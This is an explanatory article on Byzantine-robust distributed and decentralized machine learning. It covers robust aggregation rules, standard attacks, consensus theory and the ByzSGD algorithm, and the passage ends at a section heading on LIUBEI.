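# Byzantine robustness in decentralized, peer-to-peer and asynchronous learning

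## Training a model without a trusted server

Byzantine robustness in machine learning is the study of how a group of computers can train one model together when some of them send wrong or hostile messages. An honest node follows the protocol, while a Byzantine node may send anything. Lamport and colleagues used the term "Byzantine" in 1982, before the field existed, for components that fail in arbitrary ways. The primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* also counts nodes with corrupt data as Byzantine.

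Most of the research assumes a trusted central server that collects every participant's contributions. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) still describes this as the typical assumption when data owners train a model jointly under a server. It doesn't suit volunteers on the internet, small companies that pool their machines without a common owner, or sensors that can only reach nearby sensors. Without the server, the participants have to do its work themselves, and some of them may be attackers.

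### One machine, then many

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters, written as a vector x. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of Q is the vector of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way, over and over. An exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples:

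x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is the estimate and γ(t) is the step size. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise can make attacks hard to detect.

The usual way to spread SGD over many machines is to give each machine its own batch and average the gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard arrangement, with one parameter server and n workers. In each round the server sends the current parameters to all workers, each worker returns a gradient estimate, and the server combines the estimates and updates the model. The server waits for all workers, and if one sends nothing, it counts the missing vector as zero.

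A busy server becomes a bottleneck because it receives and sends n vectors every round. Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each machine keeps its own copy of the model, averages it with the copies of the few machines it is linked to, and takes a gradient step on its own data. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved that this method converges at the same rate as the server version once training runs long enough, even though each machine communicates only with its direct neighbours. In tests with up to 112 GPUs, they measured speedups of up to ten times on slow networks. However, all their machines were honest. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) observed that peer-to-peer methods that tolerate attackers generally need every node to communicate with every other node, or nearly every other, so communication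 grows as the square of the number of nodes and much of the saving is lost.

In both arrangements so far, machines work in step and must wait for the slowest one. Asynchronous training removes this wait. A server can apply each gradient as soon as it arrives, even if other updates have changed the model since the worker read it. The number of those updates is the gradient's staleness. According to Lian and colleagues, earlier proofs show that asynchronous training with honest workers keeps its speedup as long as staleness is bounded. Peers can also work asynchronously. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) studies a version in which nodes exchange values at random times, without a common clock.

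### What the attacker can and cannot do

The standard threat model assumes that Byzantine nodes coordinate and know the algorithm, the data and the current model of every honest node. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, also allow a Byzantine node to send different values to different neighbours. Few real attackers know as much as this model assumes, but a defence that survives such an attacker also survives a broken machine, a stalled process or a badly sampled dataset, so its designers don't have to predict which of these will occur.

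The attacker's abilities are still limited. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that the attacker cannot change an honest node's state or tamper with a message between two honest neighbours. The attacker also cannot forge an identity. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by having every participant publish a public key and sign its messages, so nobody can impersonate an honest node or alter what it broadcast.

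Papers often make two further assumptions without drawing attention to them. The first is that the attackers are the same nodes throughout. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) lets the set of attackers change from round to round, but *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that no algorithm can then converge to the optimum. The second assumption rules out Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, which is easy inside a company but much harder in an open volunteer project.

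### Why the average fails, and what can replace it

Suppose ten workers each send a gradient for a single parameter. Nine are honest and send 1, but the tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so the update is the same size as it would be if all ten were honest, but in the opposite direction.

An attacker can make the average of n messages equal any target U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other messages, which here is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. Blanchard and colleagues proved that an attacker can do the same to every weighted sum with non-zero weights, for any target vector, so giving the workers unequal weights is no defence. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would work, but the server would already have to know who the attacker is.

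A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something that a minority cannot drag arbitrarily far. Four basic ones recur throughout the literature.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point whose summed distance to all received vectors is smallest.
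- Clipping keeps every message but limits its reach: if a vector lies farther than a radius τ from a chosen centre, the rule shortens the difference z between them to min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z.

With nine messages of 1 and one of −19, the two medians return 1, as does the trimmed mean if it drops one value at each end. Clipping around the centre 1 with radius 0.5 turns −19 into 0.5, and the average is then 0.95. The attacker still has some influence, but sending minus one million would give it no more than sending −19. On a network, the natural centre is the node's own model.

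*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) sorts the workers into groups, averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages. This reduces to the plain average if all workers are in one group, and to the geometric median of the individual submissions if each worker is its own group. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single submitted vector. With f Byzantine workers among n, it scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors and selects the vector with the lowest score. Krum requires n > 2f + 2.

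None of this comes free. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, put a floor under the damage. Let n machines hold N examples each, with a fraction α of the machines Byzantine. On strongly convex problems (those with a single, well-curved minimum) no method can get its error below the order of

(1/√N) · (α + 1/√n)

Adding machines shrinks the 1/√n term, which is ordinary sampling error, but doesn't shrink the α term if the attackers' share stays the same. The trimmed mean attains this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and the number of parameters, and the median does too when each machine holds enough data.

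These rules can also fail with no attacker present. If honest gradients are +1 or −1 with equal chance, the true mean is 0, yet the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues give a lopsided distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26, and collecting more samples does not close the gap. They also trained models on a set of handwritten digits in which half the examples belonged to one class and a quarter to another. Models trained with Krum or the median-type rules learned those two classes but not the other eight. A rule that discards whatever looks unusual will also discard contributions from honest participants with unusual data, and we should expect such participants when no server owns and shuffles the data.

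### The stock attacks

Researchers test new defences against a small set of attacks. In sign flipping, the attacker sends the negative of its true gradient; Gorbunov and colleagues also multiply it by 1,000 so that it dominates an undefended average. In label flipping, the attacker computes a correct gradient on wrongly labelled examples. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, for instance, label l becomes 9 − l. The resulting gradient has an ordinary size and spread, so it may not look unusual.

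*A Little Is Enough* (2019) introduced ALIE, an attack that relies on small changes. The attackers agree on a value within the spread of the honest gradients but to one side of their mean. If five honest workers send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two attackers both send 0.7, the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. One such round does little harm, but the attackers push in the same direction every round and the shifts add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any defence that uses only the current round's messages can be left with a permanent error, proportional to the attackers' share and to the variance of the gradients. Their remedy is momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its own gradients. This partly cancels the honest noise, so a constant push in one direction becomes easier to detect.

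Inner-product manipulation (IPM) exploits the fact that an aggregate with bounded error can still point the wrong way. SGD reduces the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point in broadly the same direction. The attackers therefore send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, −ε. Xie and colleagues show the median's weakness with five numbers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Against Krum, the attackers use a small ε and send identical messages. The distance between identical messages is zero, which greatly improves the attackers' Krum scores. The attack on the median gets easier as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise around it does not.

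These attacks are still in use. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) lists sign flipping, label flipping and IPM among its Byzantine attacks, along with newer ones tailored to particular defences. But they were mostly designed against a server, and a defence that withstands them all may still be vulnerable to attacks that exploit a network's topology.

### What the server was doing

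Besides adding up gradients, an honest server holds the only copy of the model, receives every message, tracks who has contributed, and fixes the order of updates. All of the rules above implicitly rely on these functions.

When workers share a single copy of the model, all honest workers compute gradients at the same point, and their gradients differ only because of noise and differences in their data. Peers each hold their own copy, and the copies drift apart. This makes a hostile model harder to detect, because the honest models also differ from one another. An attacker can also try to push the honest copies further apart, which makes hostile models even harder to detect in the next round.

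A server's single view of all messages matters because it limits a Byzantine worker to one false message per round. Among peers, the worker can send 5 to one neighbour and −5 to another, which is called equivocation when the protocol requires it to send everyone the same value. Two honest nodes that apply the same median to different inputs get different models. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) restores the common view with a Byzantine agreement protocol. In a fully connected, synchronous network, all honest participants first agree on the same set of vectors and then apply the same deterministic rule. Agreement brings its own constraints, including that fewer than a third of the participants can be Byzantine if messages are unsigned. Even after agreeing on an update, participants cannot tell whether its proposer computed it on real data unless they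 redo the computation, as Blanchard and colleagues point out.

Decentralization also makes it harder to know how many attackers to defend against. A server with 20 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, must tolerate hostile values in a tenth of its inputs. If the same 20 machines form a sparse network, an honest node with four neighbours may have both attackers among them, so that two of the five values it averages, including its own, are hostile. He and colleagues conclude that the overall fraction of Byzantine nodes is irrelevant on a network, and that robustness depends instead on the Byzantine weight, the total weight that an honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. To use the trimmed mean, a node must be told how many values to drop, and it has no obvious way to work this out when it sees only its own neighbourhood. If identities are easy to create, no such number is reliable, since one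 attacker can fill a neighbourhood with invented participants.

Asynchronous training gives up the order that rounds provide. A server that works in rounds can compare n gradients computed on the same model, one from each worker. A server that applies each gradient on arrival has only one at a time, so taking a median can't filter out a bad one. A fast attacker can submit twenty updates while an honest worker prepares one. It can also send an old gradient, or send nothing for a long time, and look like a slow machine.

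### Gossip with three nodes

Peers on a network usually average by gossip. The machines that a node has direct links to are its neighbours. Node i gives a mixing weight W(i,j) to each neighbour j and a weight W(i,i) to itself. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. In every round each node replaces its value with the weighted average

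x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W(i,j) · x_j(t)

For training, x_i is the node's whole model, and each node also takes a gradient step on its own data in every round.

Three nodes are connected in a line, A – B – C, and each link has weight 1/3. B gives its own value weight 1/3, while A and C give theirs weight 2/3. The nodes start at 0, 3 and 9, which average 4. In the first round A moves to 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1, B to (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4, and C to 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 9 = 7. The left half of the table continues the calculation. In the right half, C is Byzantine and sends 9 in every round.

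| Round | A (all honest) | B (all honest) | C (all honest) | A (C Byzantine) | B (C Byzantine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 2.89 | 5.22 |
| limit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

When all three nodes are honest, they converge to the true average at a speed that depends on how well the network is connected. When C is Byzantine, A and B should reach 1.5, the average of their own starting values, but they end at 9. If C had kept sending a million, they would have ended at a million. A has no link to C, so the damage reaches it through B, which is honest. Gaucher and colleagues state more generally that under plain gossip, one Byzantine node can drive all honest nodes to any position.

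Suppose instead that B is the Byzantine node. It sends 0 to A and 9 to C in every round, so A stays at 0 and C stays at 9. No aggregation rule can help, because the value each honest node receives always matches its own. He and colleagues therefore assume that the honest nodes still form a connected network after the Byzantine nodes and their links are removed.

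## Agreement when some participants lie

Computer scientists first studied lying participants in fault-tolerant control systems, where several processors do the same job and have to synchronize their clocks. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) pointed out that the seemingly obvious method of averaging the clocks fails if a faulty processor equivocates, meaning that it reports different times to different processors.

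Interactive consistency requires every honest node to end up with the same list of n values, one for each node. The entry for an honest node must be the value that node holds. The entry for a Byzantine node can be anything, as long as all honest nodes record the same value.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) broke this task into single broadcasts. A general sends an order to his lieutenants, and he or any of them may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the general is loyal, it must be the order he gave. Running the procedure once with each node as the general produces the shared list.

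### Three nodes and one liar

Suppose node A sends a value, 0 or 1, to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. A is honest and sends 1 to both, but C is Byzantine and tells B that A sent 0. B has to accept 1, because A is honest.

Now suppose A is the Byzantine node. It sends 1 to B and 0 to C, and both report truthfully what they received. B has received the same messages as before, so it accepts 1 again. C has received 0 from A and a report of 1 from B, as it would if A were honest and B were lying, so it has to accept 0. The two honest nodes have accepted different values.

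More rounds of messages don't help, since the Byzantine node can keep its lies consistent. Pease and colleagues proved in 1980 that even an unlimited exchange of messages fails. Lamport and colleagues give an informal argument much like the one above, but warn readers to distrust it because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results in this area. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

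The same limit applies to larger groups. If some protocol let 3f nodes tolerate f Byzantine ones, three nodes could run it by each simulating f nodes. One liar among the three would control only f of the simulated nodes, so the three could reach agreement despite the liar, which is impossible. Agreement by unsigned messages therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1. According to Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault.

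Adding a fourth node, D, fixes the example. B, C and D each tell the other two what A sent them, so each holds three reports. Each accepts the majority value, or a default value if there is no majority. If A is honest and sends 1 while D lies, B holds 1, 1 and 0 and accepts 1. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all hold the same three reports and accept the same value.

With more attackers, nodes also have to relay reports of reports, for f + 1 rounds in total. With ten nodes and three attackers, a single broadcast using the method of Lamport and colleagues takes 3,609 messages.

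### What signatures change

B couldn't tell whether A or C had lied. Digital signatures solve this problem because C can no longer forge a message from A. If A signs a 1 for B and a 0 for C, B and C exchange what they received and both have proof that A signed two different values. They then apply the same default rule.

In the general version, each node adds its signature to any new value and passes it on. A value that first appears in round f + 1 carries f + 1 different signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent it to everyone. This works for any number of Byzantine nodes. Lamport and colleagues proved that it also works on sparse networks if the honest nodes form a connected network, which is the condition He and colleagues assume for gossip. The unsigned algorithm by Lamport and colleagues needs many more links, and with only 3f + 1 nodes it needs a direct link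 between every pair.

Signatures show who sent a value, but a Byzantine node can still sign a false one. Even with a shared list, a median or majority vote is safe only if most of the entries come from honest nodes. This is a reason to want n ≥ 2f + 1, the figure that Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives for systems with signatures.

The signed and unsigned protocols also assume that a node can detect a missing message. In practice this requires a time limit, which only works if honest messages reliably arrive within it. An asynchronous network has no limit on message delay, so a silent node may be crashed, malicious or just slow.

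### Reliable broadcast

Reliable broadcast gives some protection against equivocation even without time limits. The standard source for it is Gabriel Bracha's *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (1987), and Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) describes it as one of the most important building blocks for asynchronous protocols. It requires n > 3f and works as follows.

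1. The sender sends an INIT message with its value to all nodes.
2. A node that receives the INIT sends an ECHO with the same value to all nodes. It echoes only one value.
3. A node that has received ECHOs for one value from n − f nodes sends a READY for that value to all nodes. It does the same if it has received READYs for that value from f + 1 nodes. It sends READY only once.
4. A node that has received READYs for one value from 2f + 1 nodes accepts that value.

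A node can't wait for more than n − f ECHOs, because f nodes may never reply. The blog post *Distributed systems* (2025) explains that any two groups of n − f nodes share at least f + 1 members when n > 3f. At least one shared member is honest and has echoed only one value, so two different values can't both collect n − f ECHOs. The READY messages ensure that if one honest node accepts a value, all honest nodes eventually do. At least f + 1 of the READYs the first node counted came from honest nodes, which sent them to everyone. Every honest node therefore reaches the f + 1 threshold and sends its own READY, which gives every honest node enough READYs to accept.

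For example, suppose one of four nodes, B, is a Byzantine sender. It sends 5 to A and C but −5 to D. A and C echo 5, and D echoes −5. If B also sends A an ECHO for 5, A has the three ECHOs it needs and sends READY. If B then sends C a READY for 5, C has two READYs, from A and B, and sends its own. D now has READYs from A and C, so it sends one too, and all three honest nodes accept 5, including D, which was told −5. If B sends no READY, only A sends one and no honest node accepts a value. B can choose between these outcomes, but it can't make A accept 5 while D accepts −5.

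This protocol generates a lot of traffic. The sender sends n − 1 messages, and every node then sends n − 1 ECHOs and n − 1 READYs, for a total of 27 messages with four nodes and 19,899 with a hundred. Each message carries the full value, so Decentralized Thoughts gives the total traffic for a value of ℓ bits as on the order of ℓn² bits. A model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes. Broadcasting it from one of a hundred nodes would generate about 40 terabytes of traffic, and if every node broadcast a model of that size, the total would be about 4 petabytes per training round. Nodes can avoid much of this traffic by echoing a short cryptographic fingerprint instead of the full model, but every model still has to reach every node.

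### Exact agreement without a clock

Reliable broadcast allows honest nodes to wait forever when the sender is Byzantine. In a consensus protocol, by contrast, the nodes start with their own values and must eventually settle on one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this in an asynchronous network, even for a single bit, if one node may crash. The result holds even when no node is Byzantine and the network eventually delivers every message intact and exactly once.

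A state is bivalent if either decision can still follow from it. At least one starting state must be bivalent. A line of starting states can run from "every node holds 0" to "every node holds 1", changing one node's value at a time. If each state in the line had a fixed outcome, two neighbouring states would lead to different decisions while differing in only one node's value. But if that node crashed before sending anything, the other nodes couldn't tell the two states apart and would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

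The rest of the proof shows that the network can always deliver the message that has waited longest and still leave the outcome open, as long as it may deliver some other messages first. If it couldn't, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering that message leads to 0 from one and 1 from the other. If the step and the message belong to different nodes, their order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ. If they belong to the same node, the other nodes must be able to decide without it, because it may have crashed, and whatever they decide contradicts one of the two outcomes. By repeating this process, the network can deliver every message without the nodes ever deciding. This can happen even if no node crashes, because the nodes must allow for the possibility that one has.

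This result concerns the worst possible timing, and Fischer and colleagues say it doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. They suggest assuming more about delays, or requiring termination only with probability 1. Bracha and Toueg took the second approach in 1985 and showed that, if message delivery is fair, randomized agreement with Byzantine nodes is possible exactly when more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest.

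### Settling for nearly the same value

Training doesn't strictly need exact agreement, since two copies of a model that differ slightly can both be useful. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied the weaker goal of approximate agreement on single numbers. Honest nodes must end with values within a chosen distance ε of each other, and each of these values must lie between the smallest and largest values that honest nodes started with.

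In the synchronous version with four nodes, one of them Byzantine, each node sends its value to the others, drops the highest and lowest of the four values it holds, and averages the remaining two. In this example, the honest nodes A, B and C start at 0, 3 and 6, and the fourth node equivocates, meaning it sends different values to different nodes.

| Node | Own value | Fourth node sends | Values held | Values kept | New value |
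|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0, 3, 6, 100 | 3, 6 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | −100 | −100, 0, 3, 6 | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0, 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3 | 3 |

The spread of the honest values falls from 6 to 3. Each node drops its lowest and highest values, so any false value that survives lies between two honest ones. With larger f, nodes drop the f lowest and f highest values and average an evenly spaced selection of the rest. Dolev and colleagues proved that the spread at least halves in every round if n ≥ 3f + 1, and that it shrinks faster when attackers make up a smaller share of the nodes. With ten nodes and one attacker, it falls to at most an eighth of its previous size each round. They also showed that no other rule of this kind guarantees a faster reduction in a single round.

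If one honest node is removed, the honest values are 0 and 6. The Byzantine node sends 0 to the first honest node and 6 to the second, so the first holds 0, 0 and 6, and the second holds 0, 6 and 6. After each drops its lowest and highest values, they still have 0 and 6, and the attacker can repeat this forever. No other rule would solve this, because approximate agreement on a sender's value is subject to the same one-third limit as exact agreement, as Lamport and colleagues had already shown.

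The 1985 impossibility result does not apply to this weaker goal. In an asynchronous network, each node works with the first n − f values that arrive in a round. Up to f of these may be false, and up to f honest values may be missing, so the lists of two honest nodes can differ in 2f places. The rule of Dolev and colleagues therefore requires n ≥ 5f + 1. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced this to 3f + 1, which *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) describes as optimal.

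The attackers may change from round to round, as long as no more than f participants are faulty at once. Changing attackers are a bigger problem for SGD, which must reach a particular value, than for approximate agreement, where any value within the range of the honest participants' values is acceptable.

### Why models are too large

For a model with d parameters, "between the honest values" has no obvious meaning. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

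Agreeing on each coordinate separately doesn't guarantee this. In their example, three honest nodes hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth node is Byzantine. Coordinate-by-coordinate agreement could produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each entry is within the honest range, but the entries sum to 1/2, whereas the entries of any honest vector, or any weighted average of the honest vectors, sum to 1.

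Vaidya and Garg proved that approximate agreement inside the hull is possible in an asynchronous network if and only if

n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1

For exact agreement in a synchronous network, n must be at least the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1.

The number of nodes needed depends on the dimension because any node might be the liar. Suppose three nodes hold the corners of a triangle, and one of them may be Byzantine. A safe result has to lie in the hull of the other two, whichever node is lying, so it would have to be on all three sides of the triangle at once, and no point is. In d dimensions the triangle becomes a figure with d + 1 corners, and the same argument rules out d + 1 nodes. In an asynchronous network one more node may be slow, so the rest have to finish without its vector, and d + 2 nodes aren't enough either. Each node that finishes may then have only one safe choice, its own starting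 vector, so it can't move, like the nodes at 0 and 6. Sharing the full list of vectors wouldn't help, because the nodes still couldn't tell which one is false.

Even small models have too many parameters for this to be practical. A linear classifier that sorts images of 28 × 28 pixels into ten classes has 7,850 parameters, so tolerating a single Byzantine node would take 7,853 nodes. A model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion nodes for each attacker. The synchronous algorithm of Vaidya and Garg also requires heavy computation, because it solves a linear program with constraints for every possible group of n − f nodes, and the number of groups grows very quickly as f grows with n.

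Researchers have since looked for weaker conditions, as in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (2016). Dotan and colleagues restore the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 when nodes can check whether an input is valid, but no one has such a check for gradients that takes little computation. Newer papers, including one by Darya Melnyk cited in *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (2026), use enclosing balls instead of convex hulls.

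Agreeing on each coordinate separately avoids the dependence of n on d, but small errors add up. An attacker who shifts each of a billion coordinates by 0.01 moves the whole vector by 0.01 × √(10⁹), or about 316. For training, the result's distance from the honest average matters more than whether it lies in the hull, and averaging agreement aims to keep that distance small.

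## ByzSGD: replicating a server that may itself be malicious

The simplest way to avoid relying on one server is to run several copies of it and assume that some are Byzantine. In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) say they are the first to do this for SGD. Their example is a hospital or bank that trains one model across its branches and fears that an attacker could take over the central server. They first called their algorithm GuanYu. In 2020 El-Mhamdi and colleagues merged the paper with a follow-up on a faster method, LIUBEI, and called the combined algorithm ByzSGD.

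### The standard way to copy a server

Engineers usually replicate a server with state machine replication. The replicas run a consensus protocol to agree on the updates and their order, then apply them in that order. All honest replicas go through the same states, so the rest of the system can treat them as one reliable server.

To agree on each update during training, the replicas would have to keep exchanging gradients and models, which can take up hundreds of megabytes each. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) adds that the workers would need replicas too, computing on the same batch of data, which is a problem if the data is private. In an asynchronous network, deterministic consensus may also never finish.

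ByzSGD avoids these costs by settling for approximate agreement, so the honest servers' copies can differ slightly along the way.

### One training step

All honest servers start from the same random model. Each step then works as follows.

1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive and computes a gradient at that median.
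3. Each worker sends its gradient to every server.
4. Each server combines the first gradients to arrive, using a robust aggregation rule, and updates its own model.

As in reliable broadcast, no node waits for more than n − f messages. For a worker, n and f count the servers, and for a server, they count the workers.

The robust rule in step 4 is minimum-diameter averaging (MDA). A server that has q gradients and allows for f Byzantine workers considers every group of q − f gradients, picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. For example, if the server receives 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 9 and allows for one Byzantine worker, it averages the first three and gets 1.2. The number of groups can grow exponentially, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice because the network is the bottleneck.

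ByzSGD keeps the two communication rounds of an ordinary parameter server but sends many more messages. With 20 workers and 5 servers, each step sends 100 models and 100 gradients, compared with 20 of each for a single server. The largest model in the experiments, ResNet-200, has about 63 million parameters and takes up 239 megabytes, so one step would generate about 48 gigabytes of traffic instead of about 10.

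### Why honest servers drift apart

Suppose there are four workers, one of them Byzantine, and the honest workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0. Each server takes the first three gradients to arrive and averages the two that are closest to each other. One server receives 1.0 and 1.4, plus 0.9 from the Byzantine worker, and gets 0.95. Another receives 1.4 and 2.0, plus 2.1 from the Byzantine worker, and gets 2.05. Both servers followed the protocol, but one makes an update more than twice as large as the other's.

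The Byzantine worker adds to the drift by equivocating, but late messages alone can cause it even if every worker is honest. Drift can also lead to more drift, because once the servers hold different models, workers may compute their gradients at different points, which makes the gradients differ more in the next step.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the aggregates of two honest servers never differ by more than three times the largest distance between honest gradients. This limits the drift in a single step, but the differences can add up over many steps. The servers therefore have to compare models at least once every T steps, where

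T ≤ 1/(3 · η · l)

Here η is the initial step size and l is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the model changes. In the experiments the limit was 333 steps. The derivation assumes honest gradients differ only because the models differ, ignoring noise from different batches, so the formula is better read as a rough guide than as a strict safety limit.

### Pulling the copies back together

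Every T steps, each server sends its model to the other servers. It then replaces its model with the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive, including its own. According to the LIUBEI paper, GuanYu needed a third communication round in every step, whereas ByzSGD adds that round only every T steps.

If most of the models a server uses are honest, each coordinate of the median lies within the range of the honest values. The exchange therefore can't widen that range. Whether it narrows the range depends on which messages arrive first.

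Suppose there are five servers and the model has a single parameter. Servers A and B hold 0, and C and D hold 8. The fifth is Byzantine and sends each server the value that server already holds. Each server uses four values: its own, the Byzantine one, and the first two to arrive from other honest servers. The median of four values is the average of the middle two.

| First two honest values to arrive | A's four values | A's new value | C's four values | C's new value |
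|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each side | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0 | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 8 |
| Both from the other side | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 4 | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 4 |

B gets the same result as A, and D gets the same result as C. In the first case, nothing changes, and the attacker can repeat the attack for as long as messages keep arriving in that order. In the second case, all four honest servers agree after one exchange.

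El-Mhamdi and colleagues rule out an endless run of unfavorable message deliveries by assuming that, in every exchange, each possible pattern of which honest servers hear from which others has at least some fixed probability ρ > 0. This is a strong assumption for an asynchronous network. In the impossibility proof of Fischer and colleagues, messages can arrive in the worst order every time, and an attacker who can delay messages between honest servers could cause the same here. The averaging rule of Dolev and colleagues does not need this assumption, since it shrinks the spread whatever the order of delivery, but it requires n ≥ 5f + 1.

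Even if the assumption holds, the honest models are only guaranteed to converge very slowly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the models' spread as the sum of each coordinate's range. They prove that each exchange multiplies the expected spread by at most 1 − ρ/4, where ρ is the probability of the least likely pattern. With nine servers, one of them Byzantine, and four models per median, there are 56⁸ possible patterns, or about 97 trillion, so ρ is at most about one in 97 trillion. Real networks will probably do far better, but the proof doesn't show this.

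The main theorem states that the gradient shrinks to zero at every honest server. However, it assumes that the gradient has at least a minimum size, and this minimum grows with the number of parameters and with 1/ρ. The proof therefore shows progress only while the gradient is large, not near a good model, where it is small. It also assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, which is doubtful when the workers are branches of a hospital or bank.

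### Up to a third of each

ByzSGD is meant to tolerate Byzantine machines among both the workers and the servers, up to about a third of each. It requires at least 3f + 1 workers if f workers are Byzantine, and at least 3f + 2 servers if f servers are. If a node waits for messages from n − f of n machines, f of those messages may be false, so most of them are sure to be honest only if n − f > 2f. The extra server is meant to help the median pull honest models together.

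El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a limit of one-third Byzantine inputs optimal for asynchronous networks. No robust rule can handle Byzantine inputs that make up half or more of the total, even in a synchronous network, and waiting for only n − f messages lowers the limit from half to a third.

The detailed proof of contraction requires more servers than these figures suggest. Each server must use at least 2f + 2 models, but no more models than half the number of honest servers. Together these conditions imply n ≥ 5f + 4, so tolerating one Byzantine server would require nine servers instead of five. The lower figure can still be justified if every server waits for n − f models. There must then be a positive probability that every honest server receives models from all the other honest servers and from no Byzantine one, in which case they all compute the same median. But this argument relies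 even more heavily on the assumption about message delivery.

### What it cost and what it withstood

The experiments used up to 20 workers and 6 servers, all without GPUs. The main task was to train a network of about 1.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Without attackers, ByzSGD's final accuracy was around 5% lower than that of ordinary TensorFlow, a machine learning framework. Its slowest configuration took about 32% longer to reach 60% accuracy. Across models of different sizes, the throughput overhead was 28–220% for the asynchronous version and 24–176% for a synchronous one.

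El-Mhamdi and colleagues then made one server Byzantine and tried four attacks. The server reversed the sign of its model, set a random tenth of the weights to zero, replaced the weights with random numbers, or multiplied each weight by 1.035. Training still reached high accuracy in every case. However, none of these attacks was designed, like the one in the five-server example, to keep the honest servers' models apart by sending each server the model it already holds.

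Byzantine workers did more damage. Under the ALIE attack, in which they send small false gradients that fall within the spread of the honest ones, the damage became clear once more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With 8 Byzantine workers out of 20, which only the synchronous version is meant to tolerate, accuracy fell from 67% to around 40%. The honest gradients were too noisy for MDA's guarantee to apply. Larger batches reduced the noise and improved robustness, but when a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, even batches of 256 examples left too much noise for the guarantee to hold.

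### LIUBEI: checking one server instead of asking them all

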